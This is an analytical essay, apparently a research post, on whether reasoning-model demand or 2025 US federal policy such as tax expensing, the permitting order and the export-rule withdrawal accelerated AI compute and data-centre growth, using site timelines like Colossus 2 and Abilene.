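If demand for reasoning models caused a bend, the effects should appear first in RL, then in chip deliveries, and then in new data centres. Developers could increase RL within months of September 2024. Extra chips ordered that month would arrive 12 to 18 months later, between September 2025 and March 2026, and a new gigawatt-scale data centre would open around autumn 2026. If buyers waited for revenue before ordering, the chips would arrive later. A bend in chip sales that began before late 2024 would need another cause.

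Prices can help show whether demand or supply caused a rise in compute growth. When buyers want more chips, both the price and the quantity sold tend to rise, whereas when chips or data centres become easier to produce, the quantity rises but the price tends to fall. If growth sped up while rental prices rose, demand would be the more likely cause, although it could be demand for AI in general.

Comparing companies could help show whether reasoning models drove the growth in compute. If they did, developers that sell reasoning models and coding agents should expand their compute faster than companies that use chips mainly for recommendations or image generation, both in the United States and elsewhere. Within each developer, compute for RL and inference should at first grow faster than compute for pretraining.

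| What to look for | Expected from reasoning demand | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute | outgrows pretraining from late 2024 | 10x from o1 to o3 in four months |
| Revenue | rises before chip deliveries do | Anthropic's revenue up 14x in a year, compute spending 3.8x |
| Rental prices | rise while capacity grows | up about 30% in early 2026 |
| Leading developers' capacity | outgrows the world's stock | 4.2x against about 3x in 2025 |
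| Chip sales | grow faster for several years | about 3.1x a year for most of 2025, but 2.5x on average since 2024 |
| Inference share of compute | rises | higher at OpenAI in 2025, lower at Anthropic in 2026 |

The evidence for higher demand is much stronger than the evidence for faster growth in chip supply. When factories and power companies cannot expand quickly, strong demand can raise prices for a long time before it raises the growth rate of chip sales. It is also unclear whether reasoning models caused the leading developers' faster growth, because OpenAI's capacity had already grown 3.7x in 2024, when it had sold reasoning models for only a few months.

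Faster growth in the largest training runs is the least specific sign that reasoning models changed the use of compute. These runs could grow faster because developers added RL to pretraining, used revenue to pay for a bigger cluster, or moved chips away from experiments.

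## What federal policy could have changed, and when

By the time President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, construction had started at every data centre that would hold the size record before summer 2026. Construction of Colossus 2, which took the record in summer 2026, began less than six weeks after the inauguration, but the approvals it needed came mainly from Mississippi. It is harder to rule out that federal policy affected chip purchases, which can change sooner than construction, or that a decision not to enforce a rule had an immediate effect.

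### The measures of 2025

How soon a measure can raise training compute depends on what it changes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying up to $1 billion of GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years. Epoch AI currently estimates 2.1 years for gigawatt-scale sites. The last column of the table adds these times to the date of each measure.

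| Date (2025) | Measure | How it could raise training compute | Earliest plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | President Biden's order on AI infrastructure | federal land for data centres | early 2027 |
| 20-23 January | President Trump's first orders on AI and energy | fewer federal rules, faster energy permits | mid-2025 for chips, early 2027 for new sites |
| 21 January | Stargate announcement | private investment of up to $500 billion | mid-2025 for chips, early 2027 for new sites |
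| 13 May | Withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule | no new limits on chip exports | late 2025, at sites abroad |
| 4 July | Full expensing in the tax act | earlier tax deductions for equipment | early 2026 |
| 23 July | AI Action Plan and data-centre permitting order | faster reviews, financial support, federal land | late 2027 |

A model trained at a new site would be released even later, because training takes several months. The July permitting order is therefore very unlikely to lead to new gigawatt-scale sites in time to affect models released before 2028.

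The January orders removed few limits on training. Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but had not restricted those runs. Trump revoked it on his first day. Three days later he told officials to write an action plan within 180 days, so most of the new policy was left for July. He also declared an energy emergency to speed up permits for power projects, which take years to build.

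OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, but its funding was private. Construction at its first site, Abilene, had begun almost eight months earlier. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* later reported that the joint venture had not signed any contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, so the limits never took effect. The withdrawal may have helped sites such as Stargate UAE, where Epoch AI projects 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028. But it would have increased worldwide computing capacity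 only if Nvidia could not have sold the same chips elsewhere. Buyers in the United States wanted more chips than they could get, so Nvidia could probably have sold them there.

### How much a tax deduction can do

It is easier to put an upper limit on the effect of full expensing. A company that buys servers normally deducts their cost from its taxable profit over six tax years, starting with 20% in the first. Under the earlier law, it could deduct part of the cost immediately and spread only the rest. The immediate share was 40% in 2025 and would have fallen to 20% in 2026 and zero in 2027. The July act raised it to 100% for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

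For $100 of chips bought in 2026, the first-year deduction rises from 20 + 0.2 × 80 = $36 to $100. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the buyer's tax bill that year falls by

(100 − 36) × 0.21 ≈ $13.40,

and its later tax bills rise by the same total. If the buyer spends the whole saving on more chips, which bring savings of their own, its purchases rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.134) ≈ 1.16.

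Chip sales that grow 2.5x a year rise by this much in just under two months. The factor would be 1.20 for chips bought in 2027, when the old law would have allowed no immediate deduction. A company that already has enough cash gains only the interest on the delayed tax, about 2% of the chips' price at an 8% interest rate.

The tax change could therefore have caused a small jump in chip purchases within a year, but not a lasting rise in their growth rate. The large cloud companies, which own most AI chips, can use the deduction immediately, unlike companies without taxable profits.

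### What the permitting order requires

The July order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, chip factories and equipment they depend on. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), tells federal agencies to:

- exempt more kinds of construction from full environmental review
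- track large projects on a public dashboard and move them to a faster process
- change rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws where these affect data centres
- offer loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements
- make federal land available, including on military bases.

In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House promised a "rapid and efficient buildout". Most of the steps in the executive order needed further decisions first. Financial support depended on money from Congress, and agencies had until 19 January 2026 for tasks such as reviewing permits for building in wetlands and waterways. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many parts of the order require changes to existing regulations,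 which take a long time and often lead to lawsuits.

Federal environmental review applies only to federal actions, such as leasing public land, paying for a project or granting a federal permit. A company that builds on private land with its own money can often avoid it. The company may still need an air permit under the Clean Air Act, but usually gets it from a state or local agency. The order could speed up construction most on federal land, which initially had no large AI data centres.

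In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House said environmental permitting and other rules made it "almost impossible to build" digital infrastructure fast enough, as quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*. Amazon and xAI had nevertheless built quickly. Amazon already had seven buildings running at New Carlisle, 16 months after clearing the land, and xAI had opened Colossus 1 less than four months after starting work. However, these are the fastest cases, and they do not show how many other projects permits had delayed or stopped.

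Biden had already offered federal land for data centres. His January 2025 order told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, and aimed for data centres to operate there by the end of 2027. Trump's July order revoked Biden's and made a new offer. The next day, the Energy Department named four sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory. Any estimate of the policy's effect should compare Trump's offer with Biden's, which had stricter conditions on clean power, rather than with no offer at all.

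### When the largest sites began

Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible land clearing or building work.

| Site | Construction began | First capacity | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (Ohio) | April 2022 | September 2025 | 41 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Georgia) | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 |
| Colossus 1 (Tennessee) | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 |
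| Abilene (Texas) | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |

These dates are approximate. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records the first land clearing on 9 February 2024, while DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start of construction in September 2024. Both dates are before the change of administration.

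The search for land for Fairwater Atlanta began earlier. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that QTS, which built the site for Microsoft, bought 615 acres there for $154 million and that the project became public in August 2022. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* shows land clearing eight months later.

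A data center's owner may decide on its final size after construction starts. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the land clearing in May 2024 was for two of the eight buildings. A 200-megawatt substation from 2022 could power both. Crusoe, which is building the site, announced the other six in March 2025, so three quarters of the capacity comes from an expansion that policy could in principle have encouraged. But the first two buildings could hold GPT-6 Astra's reported training cluster, so OpenAI could have trained the model entirely in buildings that Crusoe began under Biden.

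Some decisions about power for Abilene also came early. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines and began clearing land for them in December 2024, when the shell of the first building was complete.

Prometheus also grew in ways Meta may not have planned at the start. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the site as a mix of ordinary data centres, rented buildings and weatherproof tents. Meta began clearing land for a new group of tents around June 2025. The project also needed two gas plants, and Cleanview reports that a state body, Ohio's power siting board, approved them in June and September 2025. The first approval came within about half a year of the application and before the July order.

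The new tents were built faster than the power plants. In August 2026, infrared video from a drone showed that four of the six tents next to the first plant were running. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no power. A faster building permit would have made little difference to these twelve, because they would only have stood longer without electricity.

xAI converted an empty appliance factory into Colossus 1. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, in the newsletter infrastructureresearch, the building was bought in December 2023 and the Tennessee Valley Authority approved its first grid power eleven months later. The Authority is a federally owned utility, so this was a federal decision that helped a leading AI data centre, but it came under Biden. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists a gas-turbine permit from July 2025, more than a year after xAI started using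 gas generators there.

### Colossus 2 and its gas turbines

xAI began Colossus 2 with a building that already existed, a warehouse of about a million square feet from 2023. Land clearing next to it started on 28 February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the first 110,000 GB200 chips were running by 19 October. The site had four times as much capacity by June 2026.

The company also did not wait for a grid connection. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that the site had no utility power as late as May 2026. All its electricity came from gas turbines, most of them on trailers, at the site of an old power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put them in Mississippi to get approval faster.

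| Date | Decision about the Southaven turbines | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | trailer-mounted turbines need no air permit for up to a year | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
| January 2026 | such turbines are not exempt as "mobile" sources | US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| March 2026 | permit for 41 permanent turbines, about 1.2 gigawatts | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
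| June 2026 | request to dismiss a lawsuit against the turbines | US Justice Department |
| by October 2026 | some temporary turbines may run five months longer | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
| October 2026 | the lawsuit may continue | federal court |

The July 2025 decision did the most to make the fast schedule possible. The permanent turbines could not have done so, because the state approved them only in March 2026 and xAI had installed none by mid-May. In October, Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported that they were still delayed. If xAI had needed to wait for them, Colossus 2 would have opened at least a year later than it did.

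The Justice Department itself argued that Mississippi was responsible for any permits and "decided no permit was required", in a statement quoted in WPLN's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*. The federal permitting order came out in the same month as Mississippi's decision, but it directed the EPA to revise its rules in future and did not exempt any turbines.

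The direct federal help came later. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the plant without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports that on 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. By Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 had reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents by that day. The request therefore can't explain how the site became the largest in the world, though it could have helped keep the site open.

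Judge Debra Brown let the government join the lawsuit but refused to dismiss it. In a second ruling on 30 October, she found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean-air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop using them while the case continues. xAI had told the court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

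### The case for a policy effect

Federal policy most plausibly helped Colossus 2 through weak enforcement. States issue most air permits, but the EPA can also enforce the Clean Air Act. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the agency had rejected xAI's legal argument in January 2026. The plant had 27 turbines at the time and 69 by October. A stricter administration might have tried to stop this expansion, but researchers can't date a decision not to act because it leaves no order or permit.

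It is less clear that stricter enforcement would have worked in time. By the end of October, the NAACP had been in court for over six months without stopping any turbines, and xAI could have fought the EPA in court too. The company's approach also predates the administration. It brought mobile generators to Colossus 1 in June 2024, and aerial photos later showed 35 turbines there, although xAI had originally sought a permit for only 15.

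Even if xAI could not have built Colossus 2 without federal leniency, that leniency had a moderate effect on the record for the largest data centre. Without Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026 would have been Abilene, and the record would have grown about 2.4x a year since June 2025 instead of 3.2x. The effect on the world's total computing power would have been smaller than the effect on the record, because xAI's chips would have been available for other sites.

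Companies could have ordered more chips after the November 2024 election, before any new rule took effect, because they expected the new administration to favour AI. With a lead time of half a year, those chips would have arrived around May 2025. But the computing power that Nvidia and Google sold kept growing at 3.1x a year through the first three quarters of 2025.

Constant growth doesn't fully rule out an effect from federal policy, because sales might otherwise have slowed. They did slow later, but this was after the tax act and the permitting order, which should have supported growth. Tariffs on imported equipment and power shortages may have offset some of the benefit. The net effect of all federal policy could therefore be smaller than the effect of the measures that favoured AI.

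Expectations may also have influenced construction. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* records the first land clearing at this Louisiana site on 20 December 2024, between the election and the inauguration. Meta must have started planning well before November, but it could have made the project larger after the election. Public records rarely show why a company chose a project's size, so internal forecasts and board papers would be much better evidence than construction dates.

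### Comparisons that could separate the causes

One approach is to compare how long companies took to build sites that they began before and after January 2025. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects and finds that build times have fallen by five months, for projects that get as far as breaking ground. SynMax sells satellite monitoring and has an interest in showing that older forecasts are out of date. If the largest sites also opened five months earlier, and their size was growing 3.3x a year, the record at a given date would rise by a factor of

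3.3^(5/12) ≈ 1.6.

This is another one-time jump. The shorter build times could also have causes other than policy, such as prefabricated parts, on-site gas turbines, or Meta's use of tents.

A handful of large sites is too small a sample for such a comparison. The four sites in the table that did not reuse an existing building took between 16 and 41 months to open. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 40 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% cut in build times. The data could also miss a faster fit-out, because Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete unless there is better evidence.

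The 100-megawatt threshold in the July order allows a cleaner comparison. Data centres just above and just below it face similar chip prices, demand and power shortages, but only the larger ones qualify for faster federal permitting. If the order works, 110-megawatt sites should get their permits sooner than 90-megawatt sites. Developers may enlarge projects to qualify, which would make the two groups less comparable. The result would also be weak evidence about gigawatt-scale sites.

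Another approach is to compare growth in the United States with growth abroad, since demand for AI is worldwide but US permitting rules are not. The relevant quantity is

(US growth after / US growth before) / (foreign growth after / foreign growth before).

If US growth in training compute rose from 3x to 4x a year while foreign growth rose from 2.5x to 3x, the US rate would have risen by a factor of 1.33 and the foreign rate by a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.33 by 1.2 gives 1.11, so only the remaining 11% would need an explanation specific to the United States.

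The available data are far from good enough for this calculation. A data centre in Nusajaya, Malaysia, grew about eightfold between the end of 2024 and January 2026, from 34,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The US record grew less than fivefold over the same period. The Malaysian site started much smaller, so its faster growth does not show that foreign capacity as a whole grew faster. Estimates for China are especially unstable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Wuhu site at 97,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026 and 53,000 five days later, after a revision.

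US policy also affects foreign sites. US export controls restrict chip sales to China, while the end of the diffusion rule made it easier to supply chips to Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. If a US tax break led Nvidia's customers to send chips to Texas instead of Malaysia, US growth would rise and foreign growth would fall without increasing the world total.

Chip orders could reveal a policy effect sooner than construction would, but quarterly sales figures are too coarse to show which policy caused a rise. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule, the tax act and the permitting order all fell within Nvidia's quarter from late April to late July 2025. To separate their effects, researchers would need the dates on which companies signed purchase contracts. They could then check whether orders rose after the tax act among buyers with large taxable profits but not among those without.

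### The sites due in 2027 and 2028

A gigawatt-scale data centre normally takes 2.1 years to build, so one that opened in late 2026 would normally have been started in 2024. Sites started after July 2025 should mostly open from late 2027, and their developers could use the new permitting process and tax rules from the beginning. Any effect of the policy on construction should therefore be easier to find at these later sites.

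Some of the sites expected to set the next records predate the July order, so growth they produce in 2027 and 2028 would not by itself be evidence that the order had an effect. Meta began Hyperion under Biden. Epoch AI's data on QTS's Cedar Rapids site start on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration, and its data on Google's Goodnight site start in May 2025. Growth from these sites may also be slower than expected, because on 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

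Microsoft's planned expansion next to the Abilene site is a better case. Epoch AI's record of it starts in November 2025, with a projected 1.5 million H100-equivalents two years later. The six other US Stargate sites also appear in the data only from August 2025 or later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* finds that construction has begun across the country. It also notes local opposition in Michigan and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, but federal orders do little about either.

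Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, allows a comparison between two phases of construction with the same owner, state and type of building. The first 16 buildings took 22 months to go from early foundations to operation. Foundations for the next 14 were visible in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects those buildings to open in March 2028, assuming they take equally long. If the new buildings open many months earlier, faster permits could be one reason, and Amazon's experience from the first phase could be another. Amazon filed for the expansion's air permit in May 2026, so the time Indiana takes to decide will help show whether permitting was faster.
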